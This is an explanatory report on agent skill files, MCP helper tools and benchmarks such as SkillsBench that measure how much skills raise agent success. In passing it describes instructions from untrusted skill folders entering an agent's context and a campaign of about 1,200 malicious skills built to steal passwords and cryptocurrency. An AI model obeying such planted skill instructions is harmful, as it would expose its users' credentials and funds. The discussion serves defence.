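# Skill files and helper functions for LLM agents, and whether they can replace the agent's own expertise

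## What are skill files and helper functions, and how does an agent use them?

A skill file is a set of written instructions for one kind of task, kept where a language-model agent can find and read it when such a task comes up. Helper functions are tested code that the agent can run instead of writing its own. People supply both largely because a model may have general knowledge of a field but lack local details, such as which calibration a particular laboratory applies to its spectra or which column of the sales table a firm's staff have learned to distrust. The people who do the work know these details and can write them down in a skill. The usual format, a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, dates from October 2025.

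### Agents, harnesses and context windows

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next step. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents this loop as oₜ → rₜ → aₜ → oₜ₊₁, where oₜ is the agent's observation at step t, rₜ is its reasoning, aₜ is its action, and oₜ₊₁ is the next observation.

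The model can only request that a command be run or a file opened. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the output. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, combines a model with such a harness. The harness also controls what text the model receives at each step. This text, the context window, consists of the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's messages, and the tool results so far. Its size is counted in tokens, which are word fragments of roughly four characters each in English. Even when the window is very large, all the text in it adds to the cost of every further step.

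Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, including the steps and their order, the conventions, the checks and the known pitfalls. Zhou and colleagues argue that giving agents more tools provides little of this knowledge. For example, a search tool doesn't come with a rule for when to search instead of relying on memory, and a code interpreter doesn't come with a way to check whether its output makes sense. They call this shortfall the "procedural gap", and skills are meant to fill it.

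### What a skill folder contains

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as any folder that contains a SKILL.md file. The file starts with frontmatter, a short block of labelled fields. Only two fields are required: a name of at most 64 characters, and a description of at most 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. Optional fields state the licence and any special requirements, such as a certain version of Python or internet access. Another optional field, still experimental, lists tools that the skill may use without further permission.

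The instructions follow the frontmatter and are written in ordinary formatted text. The specification suggests including numbered steps, sample inputs and outputs, and common edge cases, but it doesn't require any particular structure, so a skill's usefulness depends on what its author thought to include.

Besides SKILL.md, the folder may hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates or lookup tables. Zhou and colleagues classify skills by these additional files as text-backed, code-backed or hybrid, and point out that someone has to test and version the code and keep its dependencies working. Skills vary widely in length. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) gives as examples a status-report writer of about 100 lines and an RNA-sequencing pipeline of more than 2,500, which coordinates three separate analysis programs.

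### Progressive disclosure, stage by stage

Loading twenty skills at the recommended maximum of 5,000 tokens each would use 100,000 tokens before the user's first message. Harnesses avoid this by loading skills in stages, an approach called progressive disclosure. Agent Skills, the project that publishes the format, calls the stages discovery, activation and execution.

At the start of a session, the harness scans a few agreed folders, some in the current project and some in the user's home directory, and reads the frontmatter of every SKILL.md it finds. It builds a catalogue of skill names and descriptions, usually with file locations, and puts it in the system prompt or in the description of a special loading tool, with a short instruction telling the model to load a skill when a task matches its description. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for people who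 build harnesses, estimates that each skill adds 50 to 100 tokens to the catalogue, so twenty skills add 1,000 to 2,000. That assumes short descriptions. A description that used all 1,024 allowed characters would take about 250 tokens.

Users can also turn a skill off, and some harnesses let a skill's author prevent the model from starting it unless asked. In both cases, the guide recommends leaving the skill out of the catalogue entirely. It also recommends that harnesses load skills from a downloaded project only after the user has marked the project as trusted. Otherwise, instructions from a stranger's code repository could enter the agent's context without the user noticing.

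The model usually chooses when to activate a skill. According to the guide, most harnesses do no keyword matching of their own. The model compares the request with the catalogue and, if a skill looks relevant, opens its SKILL.md with the ordinary file-reading tool or calls the loading tool with the skill's name. The full instructions then enter the context window as a tool result. Until then, the model has only the skill's name and description, so a description like "Helps with PDFs", the specification's own example of a poor one, gives it little basis for choosing. How well agents choose among many installed skills has to be measured. Users can bypass the choice by typing a command, commonly a slash followed by the skill's name, and the harness inserts the instructions directly.

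As it works, the model follows the instructions and opens further files when they become relevant. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the article that introduced the format, uses a skill for PDF documents as its example. The main file points to a second file, forms.md, which Claude reads only if the task involves filling in a form. The folder also contains a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. Claude can run this script and load only the printed result into the context window, without the script or the PDF.

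On this basis Anthropic calls the amount of material a skill can hold "effectively unbounded". That is right about storage, but it is less clear that the model can use an unlimited amount, since it must still identify when it needs a file, and each file it opens takes up space in its context window.

Loaded instructions are text, and nothing forces the model to carry out every step. The instructions can also be lost in long sessions, when many harnesses cut or summarise older messages to free space. If that happens, the agent carries on without the skill, and no error message appears. The guide therefore tells builders to exempt skill text from such pruning. Both problems matter when judging results obtained with skills.

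### A small example

Suppose a laboratory measures Raman spectra, which record how a sample shifts the wavelength of laser light, and wants its agent to analyse them the way its own staff do. An invented skill for the purpose might look like this:

```
raman-peak-fit/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── fit_peaks.py
└── references/
    └── overlapping-peaks.md
```

Part of its SKILL.md:

```
---
name: raman-peak-fit
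description: Fits peaks in Raman spectra stored as CSV files and
  reports position, width and uncertainty. Use when the user asks
  where a Raman peak lies or how broad it is.
---
1. Remove cosmic-ray spikes (one or two points wide) first.
2. Always pass the silicon reference measured the same day. Its
   line belongs at 520.7 cm-1; the script corrects the axis.
3. Run scripts/fit_peaks.py. Do not write a new fitting routine.
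4. If the residuals show a pattern, read
   references/overlapping-peaks.md and fit again.
```

A user uploads a spectrum of graphene and asks how broad the peak near 1,580 cm⁻¹ is. The model finds the matching description in the catalogue, reads SKILL.md, cleans the data and runs:

```
python scripts/fit_peaks.py sample7.csv --reference si.csv \
    --window 1500 1680 --peaks 1
```

The script prints the peak's position and width, the size of the axis correction, and a warning that the residuals (the differences between the data and the fitted curve) show a pattern near 1,620 cm⁻¹. Following step 4, the model opens the reference file, reads that defects in graphene produce a small second peak there, and reruns the script with two peaks. The main peak's fitted width is now smaller because a single curve is no longer fitted to both peaks.

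| Stage | What enters the context window | Who decides | Tokens (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Name and description | Harness, for every enabled skill | 70 |
| Activation | Instructions in SKILL.md | Model, or user by command | 600 |
| Execution | Script call and printed result, twice | Model, following steps 3 and 4 | 240 |
| Execution | overlapping-peaks.md | Model, after the warning | 1,800 |

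The whole skill takes up about 2,700 tokens here, and 70 in any session that doesn't involve spectra. The script (perhaps 3,000 tokens) and the spectrum (2,000 rows of numbers, or some 20,000 tokens) both stay outside the context window. An agent without the skill might well write a sound fitting routine but leave out the silicon correction, because the data file contains no reference to it.

### Helper functions as scripts and as MCP tools

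In the example the helper function is a script inside the skill folder. Scripts of this kind often begin as code that an agent keeps rewriting. Anthropic's staff noticed Claude producing the same program again and again to apply the company's styling to slides, so they had Claude save it as a file, and a single line in the skill's documentation now points to it. A saved script spares the agent the work and gives the same output for the same input every time. (If the script contains a mistake, it repeats that just as faithfully.)

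The other route is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and software. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presents it as a cure for a practical nuisance: every new data source used to need its own custom connection. Under MCP, a program called a server offers a list of tools, and each tool comes with a name, a description and a declared input format. The laboratory's fitting routine could be one of them:

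```
{
  "name": "fit_peaks",
  "description": "Fit peaks in a Raman spectrum",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "spectrum":  {"type": "string"},
      "reference": {"type": "string"},
      "window":    {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "number"}},
      "peaks":     {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["spectrum", "reference", "window"]
  }
}
```

The model fills in the fields, the harness passes them to the server, and the server runs the code and returns the result. The declaration makes some errors less likely. The server can reject a call without the silicon reference because it does not fit the format, whereas in the skill the same requirement is a sentence that the model may overlook. But the agent can read the script and adapt it to an unusual case, which it generally cannot do with code on someone else's server. The agent can also break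 the script by editing it. Anthropic adds that the descriptions of conventional tools tend to clutter the context window, while a script can stay out of it until the agent needs it.

A script also depends more on the environment it runs in. Griffiths (2026), in *Build once, run on any agent*, notes that skill files carry over from one agent product to another, but tools and permissions are specific to each product. If the Raman skill were copied to a harness that cannot run Python, it would still load, but step 3 would fail.

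MCP is very widely used, with close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*. But a tool declaration covers only one operation. It doesn't specify which tool to use first or how to interpret the answer. Until recently, users had to put that guidance into a prompt or maintain their own skill, as Cornelißen (2026) observes in *MCP-Server liefern jetzt eigene Skills mit*. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes a public beta, begun on 24 November 2026, in which the server can also deliver the guidance as a skill. The skill is the same folder as before. It comes with a list of its files, their sizes and their checksums (short codes that change if a file changes). The user approves exactly that list, so a file altered later no longer matches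 what the user approved.

### How skills differ from prompts, retrieval, memory files and fine-tuning

Once loaded, a skill is text in the context window, and the model processes it much as it would the same text typed by the user. Unlike an ordinary prompt, a skill is stored in a file with a description and loaded when a task calls for it. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, part of the Claude Code manual, recommends making a skill when you keep pasting the same instructions into the chat.

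*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill more strictly, as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition for applying the skill, π the policy that turns observations into actions, T the condition for finishing it, and R an interface through which other programs can call it. A prompt template has no C, T or R, so it does not count as a skill. Taken strictly, the definition would also exclude many SKILL.md folders, because the format has a field for when to start but none for when to stop. Zhou and colleagues use a looser tuple, S = (M, R, C), which matches what people actually install. Here M is the instruction document, R the accompanying resources and C the conditions for use.

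Retrieval also brings outside text into the context window. Typically, a search program compares the user's question with a collection of documents and inserts the most similar passages. These are usually fragments written for other readers, and they may state the relevant facts without explaining how to use them. A skill's instructions are loaded in full, and their author wrote them for an agent doing this kind of task. The difference is smaller with very large skill libraries, because a search program may have to choose which skills to mention in the model's context.

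Project memory files, such as CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, hold standing information about a project, including how to build the software and which naming rules apply. The harness loads them in every session, whether or not they are needed. Anthropic's manual recommends moving a section out of CLAUDE.md and into a skill once it has "grown into a procedure rather than a fact", because the body of a skill takes up no room in the context window until the skill is used.

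Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples, and the model stores what it learns in its numerical weights. Zhou and colleagues class this kind of knowledge as passive: the model absorbs it before it is used, it is hard to inspect, and it is often weak in specialised or fast-changing fields. By contrast, an expert who spots an error in a skill can quickly correct it in a text editor and give the corrected file to a different model. But models don't retain the skill, so they have to read it again in each session.

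The comparison with "muscle memory", which Zhou and colleagues favour, seems misleading. Jiang and colleagues draw a similar parallel with human experts, whose practised routines run automatically and leave working memory free. A skill file instead takes up space in the agent's working memory (its context window), sometimes thousands of tokens, whenever the agent uses it. The file may well be worth the space because it saves the agent from working out the procedure, but the agent is still reading instructions, as a newcomer would.

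### From Voyager to an open standard

The idea of storing procedures for reuse is older than language models. Jiang and colleagues trace it to ACT-R and Soar, decades-old computer models of human thought that had a separate memory for procedures. Accounts of skills in language-model agents usually start with Voyager (2023), which played the video game Minecraft and wrote all its skills itself, as code. One part of the system, the curriculum, proposed harder and harder tasks. When the agent checked its work and found that it had succeeded at something new, it saved the solution as a routine it could call in later tasks.

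Anthropic published its skill format on 16 October 2025. The format centres on written instructions, most of which Anthropic expected people to supply. It grew out of work on Claude Code, which handled general office tasks well but often lacked the procedures that real business tasks need. Within weeks, developers had posted thousands of skills and written loaders for competing agents. On 18 December 2025, Anthropic released the format as an open standard that any company could adopt.

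On 22 October 2026 Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) now hosts ten projects, including MCP. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms support the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and that people have published a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times.

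The last two figures cover a single registry, skills.sh, over seven months, according to Jones in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's own announcement. An executive at the software company Vercel built the registry, according to Anthropic's *How Vercel built an ecosystem on the open skills standard*. Earlier in 2026, Zhou and colleagues counted just over 90,000 skills on skills.sh and more than 700,000 on a rival, SkillsMP, so either growth has been very fast since then or the counts follow different rules. The figures also don't show whether people use the skills they install or whether the listed skills are any good. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign, ClawHavoc, that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in one large marketplace to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

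Public registries also leave out many of the skills that companies write for their own use. Jones reports that Block's engineers share an internal marketplace of hundreds of skills for tasks such as incident response and code review, and use them with four agents.

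## How is an agent with skills compared with one working alone?

To find out whether a skill improves an agent's work, researchers give the agent the same task several times with the skill and several times without it, then compare the results. In this paired design, the model, harness, task wording and marking stay the same, so any difference in the scores should come from the skill. Installation counts show that people want skills, but not whether agents do better work with them.

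Pairing matters because tasks differ so much in difficulty. An agent might fit clean Raman spectra nine times in ten and noisy ones almost never. If the runs with a skill happened to include more clean spectra, the skill would look useful even if it did nothing. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, write the comparison for task i as

Dᵢ = (1/r) Σ (Y with skill − Y without skill)

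where r is the number of attempts in each condition and Y is the score of an attempt, from 0 to 1. Both scores come from the same task, so its difficulty largely cancels out. The average of Dᵢ over all tasks is the estimated effect of the skill.

A fair comparison counts every run in which the skill was available, whether or not the agent opened it. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) shows that counting only the runs in which the agent opened the skill can make a useless skill look effective. Suppose every run has a 50% chance of success with or without the skill, but the agent opens it only in runs that are already on course to succeed. Every run with an opened skill then succeeds, so the skill appears to raise success from 50% to 100%. Pairing each of those runs with an independent no-skill run on the same task doesn't remove the error. Counting every run helps decide whether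 to install the skill, but it doesn't quite measure how much reading the skill helps.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

An agent without skills is autonomous in the sense that nobody has given it knowledge for the task. "Autonomous" can also mean that an agent's later steps depend on its own earlier outputs, including its mistakes, and an agent with skills can be fully autonomous in this sense.

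Some tests remove the second kind of autonomy. Mind2Web, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, scores each action on a recorded page and supplies the correct earlier actions as history, so a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. WebArena has the agent work on running websites, where a wrong click can affect later steps. An agent's score per step can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes. For example, an agent that gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.95 and can't recover from errors averages 95% per step but finishes the whole task only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time.

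Zhang cites a customer-support study in which four models all improved after fine-tuning when the test supplied the correct conversation so far. When they had to build on their own replies, they completed at most 8 of 77 workflows that needed tools. (Strict marking may explain part of this, because the test accepted only the exact reference tool calls.)

For the same reason, researchers can't test a skill by inserting it into a recorded run and keeping the rest of the recording. Gonuguntla, whose work Zhang also reviews, switched models partway through coding tasks and found that 61–94% of the later actions changed. Adding a skill may change less than switching models, but the agent still has to continue from its own new actions. In the comparisons that follow, an agent working "alone" has no supplied skills, and the agent acts on its own earlier outputs in both conditions.

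### SkillsBench's protocol

SkillsBench is the main benchmark built on this design. The first release, *SkillsBench* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), tested seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks. The current version, *SkillsBench* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), tests 18 combinations on 87 tasks, which range from finding flooded rivers in US streamflow records to repairing software builds. The team estimates that all but six of these tasks would each take a specialist at least an hour.

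Each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment that holds the task's files), a reference solution and a verifier. The agent never sees the reference solution or the verifier. The verifier is a set of test scripts, and a run must pass every test to succeed. For example, one agent extracted formulas from a PDF but failed because it left some headings in the output file. Maintainers accept a task only if its reference solution passes every test.

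The benchmark has three conditions:

- No skills: the agent gets the instruction and the task's files.
- Curated skills: the agent also gets the task's skills folder, placed where the harness normally looks for skills. The instruction is unchanged and doesn't mention skills, so the agent must choose to open them.
- Self-generated skills: the agent writes its own skills before it solves the task. In the first release it did both in one session. In the current version a fresh session does the solving, and only three of the 18 combinations include this condition.

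Every run starts in a new container, which the harness deletes afterwards. The first release ran the two main conditions five times per task. The current version runs them three times, for a total of 18 × 87 × 2 × 3 = 9,396 runs. The runs are repeated because a model can act differently on the same task even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words. In a check for the first release, two models ran ten times on the 26 hardest tasks, and the average effect stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the five-run estimate.

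Results for single tasks are much less certain. Zhang calculates that if an agent succeeds 50% of the time on every task with or without a skill, three runs per condition will still make the skill look harmful on about 34% of tasks. SkillsBench reduces this problem by pooling 54 runs per task and condition across its 18 combinations, but the largest drop it reports for any task, 7.4 points, is a difference of four runs and could easily be chance. Chettupalli and Dingari resampled the SkillsBench results and estimated that certifying a typical helpful skill with their method would take 56 paired task variants, while SkillsBench provides 18 paired results per skill.

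The remaining rules are meant to prevent leakage, where a skill contains the answer and the agent only has to copy it. Li and colleagues require skills to serve a whole class of tasks, and they ban task-specific filenames, constants, expected outputs and command sequences that solve a benchmark task. An automated agent checks each submission for such material, and human reviewers then look for other shortcuts.

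### Skill lift and normalised gain

BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, the benchmark's public dataset, uses skill lift as its main measure, which is the score with skills minus the score without them. For each score, the team averages the runs for each task and then averages across tasks, so every task counts equally.

Lift alone doesn't show how much room for improvement there was. SkillsBench therefore also reports normalised gain, a measure that Hake used in 1998 to compare physics courses whose students started at different levels:

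g = (with − without) / (1 − without)

The denominator is the failure rate without skills, so g is the share of those failures that the skills remove, net of any new failures they cause. In the first release, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, passed 22.0% of runs without skills and 45.3% with them, a lift of 23.3 points and a normalised gain of 0.233 / 0.780 = 29.9%.

| Without skills | With skills | Skill lift | g |
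|---|---|---|---|
| 22.0% | 45.3% | 23.3 points | 29.9% |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 45 points | 50% |
| 98% | 97% | −1 point | −50% |

The second and third rows are an example from Li and colleagues. Both have a g of 50% because the skill halves the failure rate, from 10% to 5% in the first case and from 90% to 45% in the second. But over 1,000 runs, the first skill adds only 50 successes because the agent could already do the work, while the second adds 450 to an agent that mostly couldn't.

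The last row, which this report adds to the pattern, shows another weakness of normalised gain (g). Near the top of the scale the denominator is tiny, so a one-point drop, which may be noise, becomes a gain of −50%. This makes g a poor guide to strong agents on easy tasks, and it is best read alongside the lift and the baseline. SkillsBench reports all three.

### Tools and data that disappear with the skill

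SkillsBench's no-skills condition removes the whole skills folder, including scripts, so the measured improvement from skills combines the effects of the advice and the ready-made code. In the Raman example, the agent would lose both the fitting routine and the instruction to use the silicon reference. If the folder also held the only copy of the silicon spectrum, the agent could not correct the axis without it, and the comparison would mainly show that the task requires that data.

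For a fair comparison, the task itself should supply everything essential, so that the agent has it with or without the skills. SkillsBench keeps the input data in the container in both conditions, and a knowledgeable person who has never seen the skills should be able to solve each task from its instructions. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also lists the permitted tools and their versions for each task, and gives the agent the same list in every condition. To separate the effect of advice from that of code, researchers can also run the agent with only the skill's scripts in one condition and only its written instructions in another.

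### Extra text and extra work

Whatever a skill contains, it makes the model's input longer and may also prompt the agent to work longer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these effects could explain part of the SkillsBench gain, and that they lack the control that would settle this, a text of equal length with no useful content.

Other teams have run such placebos. *SkillCenter* (2026) includes a condition with three irrelevant skills of matched length, and *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) gives its agents guidance about office supplies. Placebos need checking too. Chettupalli and Dingari found that one of theirs raised the pass rate, and it passed their test for helpfulness. Its text may have contained something useful, or any extra text may have helped on those tasks. A comparison with no skill can't distinguish these explanations.

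A skill's name and description can change the agent's behaviour even if the agent never opens the skill. Zhang recommends a separate condition in which the agent can see the descriptions but can't load the skills. If the score also rises in that condition, the full instructions are not responsible for that part of the gain.

Skills can also raise or lower the number of tokens a run uses. In the current SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the OpenHands harness used about 4.0 million tokens per run with skills and 1.8 million without, while Claude Opus 4.7 in the same harness went from 1.8 million down to 1.1 million. Someone deciding whether to install a skill can treat the extra work as part of what the skill does, but someone with a fixed number of tokens needs to know whether they would have done as much good without the skill. In a study Zhang discusses, Hajimiri and colleagues gave an ordinary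 web agent 15 steps instead of 10 and shortened the page descriptions it read. The agent then matched or beat three systems that add learned guidance. Claims about efficiency require the same token limit in both conditions. For other claims, it is enough to report how many tokens each condition used.

### Skills written for the test

Even a skill that doesn't state the answer may be tailored to one task. *SkillsBench Review*, Evaluating Evals' critique of the benchmark's first release, found that each skill file the reviewers examined had been submitted by the author of the corresponding task. One of these skills helps agents analyse the quarterly reports that US investment funds file with the financial regulator. Its script compares holdings "from 2025-q2 to 2025-q3", the same quarters as in the task. SkillsBench bans values taken from the task, so the leakage check either missed this or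 let it pass.

Li and colleagues state in the current version that contributors write skills independently of the benchmark, drawing on public repositories or earlier professional experience. This claim is hard to reconcile with what the reviewers found, at least for the first release.

The choice of tasks favours skills too. The contributor checklist requires a task to be "significantly easier with Skills", and maintainers reject tasks on which the conditions show no measurable difference. They also took skills from the top quarter of their quality scale. These choices suit a test of whether agents can use good skills, but they mean that the average lift should not be expected for an arbitrary task.

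One control is to use existing skills. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compares published skills, keeping their original instructions and files intact. Another control is to create the test after the skill is final. In Chettupalli and Dingari's procedure, a registry first records a digital fingerprint of the skill. The examiner then commits to a secret number, and a program combines it with a public random number generated afterwards. The result determines which variants of the task the agent will face, which prevents the skill's author from predicting them and the examiner from choosing convenient ones. In a live trial, the procedure rejected a skill that contained the answers to publicly available examples.

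### Discarded runs

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a network fault, and researchers can reasonably repeat them. Timeouts are different, because a skill can cause them by leading the agent to use a slow method. For example, an agent might pass 5 of 10 runs without a skill, and with the skill pass 4, fail 2 and run out of time on 4. The skill lowers the score from 50% to 40% if timeouts count as failures, but appears to raise it to 67% if the researchers drop those runs.

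SkillsBench has changed how it handles timeouts. The first release counted them as valid runs and didn't repeat runs in the main conditions. The current version uses a timed-out run only if no completed run can replace it, and BenchFlow computes the official leaderboard from runs that did not time out. Among the failed runs that the current paper retains, timeouts make up 1.9% without skills and 3.1% with skills. These small shares exclude any timeouts that the team had already replaced.

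A better rule depends on the cause of the failure and applies equally to both conditions. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) counts runs that end at a limit or in an agent error as ordinary attempts and rejects only system errors. Dong and colleagues repeat or flag infrastructure failures, and report the result as not comparable if the failures persist. This last step is useful because such failures can leave few tasks to score. In Chettupalli and Dingari's test on SkillsBench, harness failures left only 29 of the 87 tasks.

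### Memory and drift

Many harnesses save notes for later sessions. If an agent solves a task with a skill and writes down what worked, a later run without the skill could read the note. The baseline would then include some of the skill's advice, and the skill's measured benefit would shrink. Even within one condition, a second attempt that learns from the first is not an independent repeat.

SkillsBench's disposable containers prevent most of this. In its self-generated condition with Claude Code, however, the session that wrote the skills and the one that solved the task shared a container, so files other than the skills could pass between them. Dong and colleagues set out a stricter procedure in which every run gets a new workspace, a new session and its own history, cache and memory folders, and nothing it produces enters a later run's context.

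The model may also change between runs, because companies update the models they host. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* reused earlier no-skill runs for several of its task sets and acknowledges that it can't rule out such drift. In simulations by Chettupalli and Dingari, every decision rule they tested accepted useless skills 65–99% of the time when the stored baseline was outdated, against an intended 5%. Their remedy is to run the agent with and without the skill at the same time and in random order.

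### Harness effects mistaken for model effects

The first release of SkillsBench ran each model only in its own company's harness, so if Claude gained more from skills than Gemini, the cause could have been the model, the way Claude Code presents skills, or both. The current version tests three models in two harnesses each, and the gains differ substantially between harnesses. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands. Changing only the model or only the harness in each comparison separates the two effects.

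### The Evaluating Evals review

Evaluating Evals praises SkillsBench's paired design but questions how far its results apply outside the benchmark. Contributors earned co-authorship of the SkillsBench paper, which appeals more to graduate students than to nurses or factory engineers. The first release had 17 tasks in software engineering, three in manufacturing, two in healthcare and none in law. Healthcare and manufacturing showed the largest gains, so those gains rested on very few tasks. The current version groups its tasks into eight broader domains, each with at least five tasks.

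The verifiers narrow the selection of tasks further, because a test script can check a number or a file format but not whether a lawyer has sensibly assessed a non-compete clause. The reviewers also point out that violations of the required output format fell sharply with skills, so some of the gain may come from tidier files rather than better procedure. A badly formatted file can be a real failure in practice, but a sentence in the prompt might fix the formatting as well as a skill does.

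Their last objection is that the benchmark doesn't account for how common a task is and always provides the right skill. In practice, people usually write skills for work they do often, and an agent has to find the right one. The reviewers therefore suggest that the first release's average lift of 16.2 points may be an upper bound. This is plausible for the kinds of tasks in the benchmark. It is less convincing for professional work in general, because the reviewers also argue that skills might be most valuable in the judgement-heavy tasks that SkillsBench leaves out, and the benchmark could then understate the benefit for such work.

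The review proposes that one person write the task and another write the skill from only a general description of the work. For tasks without a single right answer, it suggests having a language model grade the work against a detailed rubric, and having experts periodically compare pairs of outputs without knowing which came from an agent with skills. It also recommends paying practitioners for their time and reporting results separately for common and rare tasks. Having different people write the task and the skill seems the most useful of these for measuring how much skills help, and it would cost little.

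### SkillBuffBench

SkillBuffBench, which Dong and colleagues announced in November 2026, varies four factors in every combination:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Skill access | No skill; a skill chosen by a person; a library from which the agent chooses |
| Memory | Off; on |
| Harness | Claude Code; Codex; OpenCode; Ginkley |
| Model | 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro |

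The library setting addresses the objection that the agent is always given the right skill, because here the agent has to find it. If the hand-picked skill raises the score by 20 points and the library raises it by 12, the agent loses 8 points by failing to find the right skill or choosing the wrong one. The memory setting tests whether a skill still helps an agent that remembers an earlier success.

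So far there are four tasks, all from the contributors' own research in materials science and biology. Their verifiers give partial credit. In one task the agent identifies a crystal from an X-ray diffraction pattern and measures its unit cell, the repeating block of its structure. The score is

y = G × (0.25 s_R + 0.25 s_χ + 0.5 s_cell)

where s_R and s_χ rate how well the calculated pattern fits the data, and s_cell rates the accuracy of the cell's dimensions. G is 1 if the agent has identified the right crystal and supplied the required files, and 0 otherwise. An agent with sub-scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 would therefore receive 0.80, but the same fit to the wrong crystal would earn nothing. This is a sensible rule, since a wrong structure can fit the data well.

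With three repeats, the plan comes to 3 × 2 × 4 × 11 × 4 × 3 = 3,168 runs. No results had appeared by early December 2026, and the paper describes the evaluation as in progress.

The design has its own weaknesses. The expert who contributes a task also contributes its skill, although Dong and colleagues say the skills are tools from real research that weren't made for the benchmark. The skills are private, so outsiders can't check them for leaked answers. One of the harnesses, Ginkley, comes from BraneMatrix, the corresponding author's company.

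The small number of tasks is a bigger problem. To estimate uncertainty, the team will use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws four tasks at random from the four available, allowing repeats, and recalculates the lift each time. It uses the same draw for every condition to preserve the pairing. But four tasks allow only 35 different draws, however many times the bootstrap repeats. The thousands of runs may show precisely how the 11 models handle these four tasks, but they provide little evidence of how much skills would help on other tasks.

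## How much do curated skills raise success rates?

Curated skills raise the average success rate on SkillsBench by about 16 percentage points, from a third of runs to half in the current version. In a similar test on real software repositories, they raise it by 0.3 points. Both are paired comparisons, so the difference between the two gains must come from the tasks, the skills, the scoring or the models.

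### SkillsBench's first release and current version

| | First release | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks scored | 84 | 87 |
| Model-harness pairs | 7 | 18 |
| Average without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Average with skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Skill lift | 16.2 points | 16.6 points |
| Smallest and largest lift of any pair | 13.6 and 23.3 | 4.1 and 25.7 |

Every model-harness pair in both releases did better with skills. The near-identical lifts in the two releases are partly a coincidence, because no model appears in both, the task list changed, and 15 of the current 18 pairs use OpenHands, an open-source harness that the first release didn't include. Even with skills, the best current pair, GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, fails about a third of its runs.

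A few tasks account for much of the gain. In the current version, the ten most improved tasks gain 67 points on average and contribute 7.7 points of the 16.6-point overall gain. One of them, a software task called llm-prefix-cache-replay, goes from 1.9% to 94.4%. Thirteen tasks have lower scores with skills.

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, tested how many of the gains on individual tasks could be due to chance. They took 8,769 public SkillsBench runs on 83 tasks, shuffled the "with skill" and "without skill" labels among each pair's runs on each task, and recalculated the gain 100,000 times. A real gain should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones. After a correction for testing many tasks at once, 30 tasks showed a significant gain and none showed a significant loss. The overall gain is real, but most individual tasks show no clear effect.

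The same runs include 921 combinations of a task and a model-harness pair in which the agent scored zero every time without skills. With skills, it scored above zero in 402 of them, or 44%.

### Grading rules that only the skill states

Zhang and Long also read the tasks' source code and found three tasks in which the verifier depends on a rule or definition that is in the skill but not in the instruction.

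In one task, the agent must calculate how far an earthquake was from a plate boundary, to within 0.01 km of the reference answer. The instruction requires a map projection without specifying which one, but the skill specifies the one used for the reference answer. Zhang and Long submitted three answers for the same, correctly identified earthquake: 3,553 km measured along the globe, 4,153 km on the projection common in web maps, and 3,878 km on the skill's projection. Only the last one passed. The skill helps here by giving the agent the projection it needs to match the reference answer, but the first answer is probably the closest to the truth, because flat maps distort long distances.

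Another task, on protein data, requires a spreadsheet with formulas. The verifier reads only the results stored in the file, but a program can write formulas without calculating them. Zhang and Long made two workbooks with the same 143 formulas. The one with stored results passed all six tests, and the one without passed three, although Excel would have calculated the missing values when it opened the file. The third task is about floods but doesn't define a flood, and the skill supplies the definition. Zhang and Long established this case only by reading the code.

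Skills raise success on these three tasks from 4.5% to 73.0%. The tasks account for 17% of the total gain in Zhang and Long's data, and excluding them lowers the average gain from 17.6 to 15.3 percentage points. (The 17.6 differs from the official 16.6 because Zhang and Long used a wider set of runs and weighted them differently.) The right correction could be smaller, since the skills for these tasks also contain other useful advice, or larger, since the audit wasn't exhaustive and llm-prefix-cache-replay hasn't been checked yet. Zhang and Long have published reworded instructions that state the missing rules, so anyone can now measure the correction by rerunning the agents with them.

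A convention of this kind belongs in a skill. For example, an agent that doesn't know the silicon correction in the Raman example will get real work wrong. But if adding one sentence to the instruction would have had the same effect, the benchmark is partly measuring the effect of leaving that sentence out.

### Differences between fields

Li and colleagues broke down the first release's results by field. The last column is the normalised gain, the net share of failures that the skills removed.

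| Field | Without skills | With skills | Lift (points) | g |
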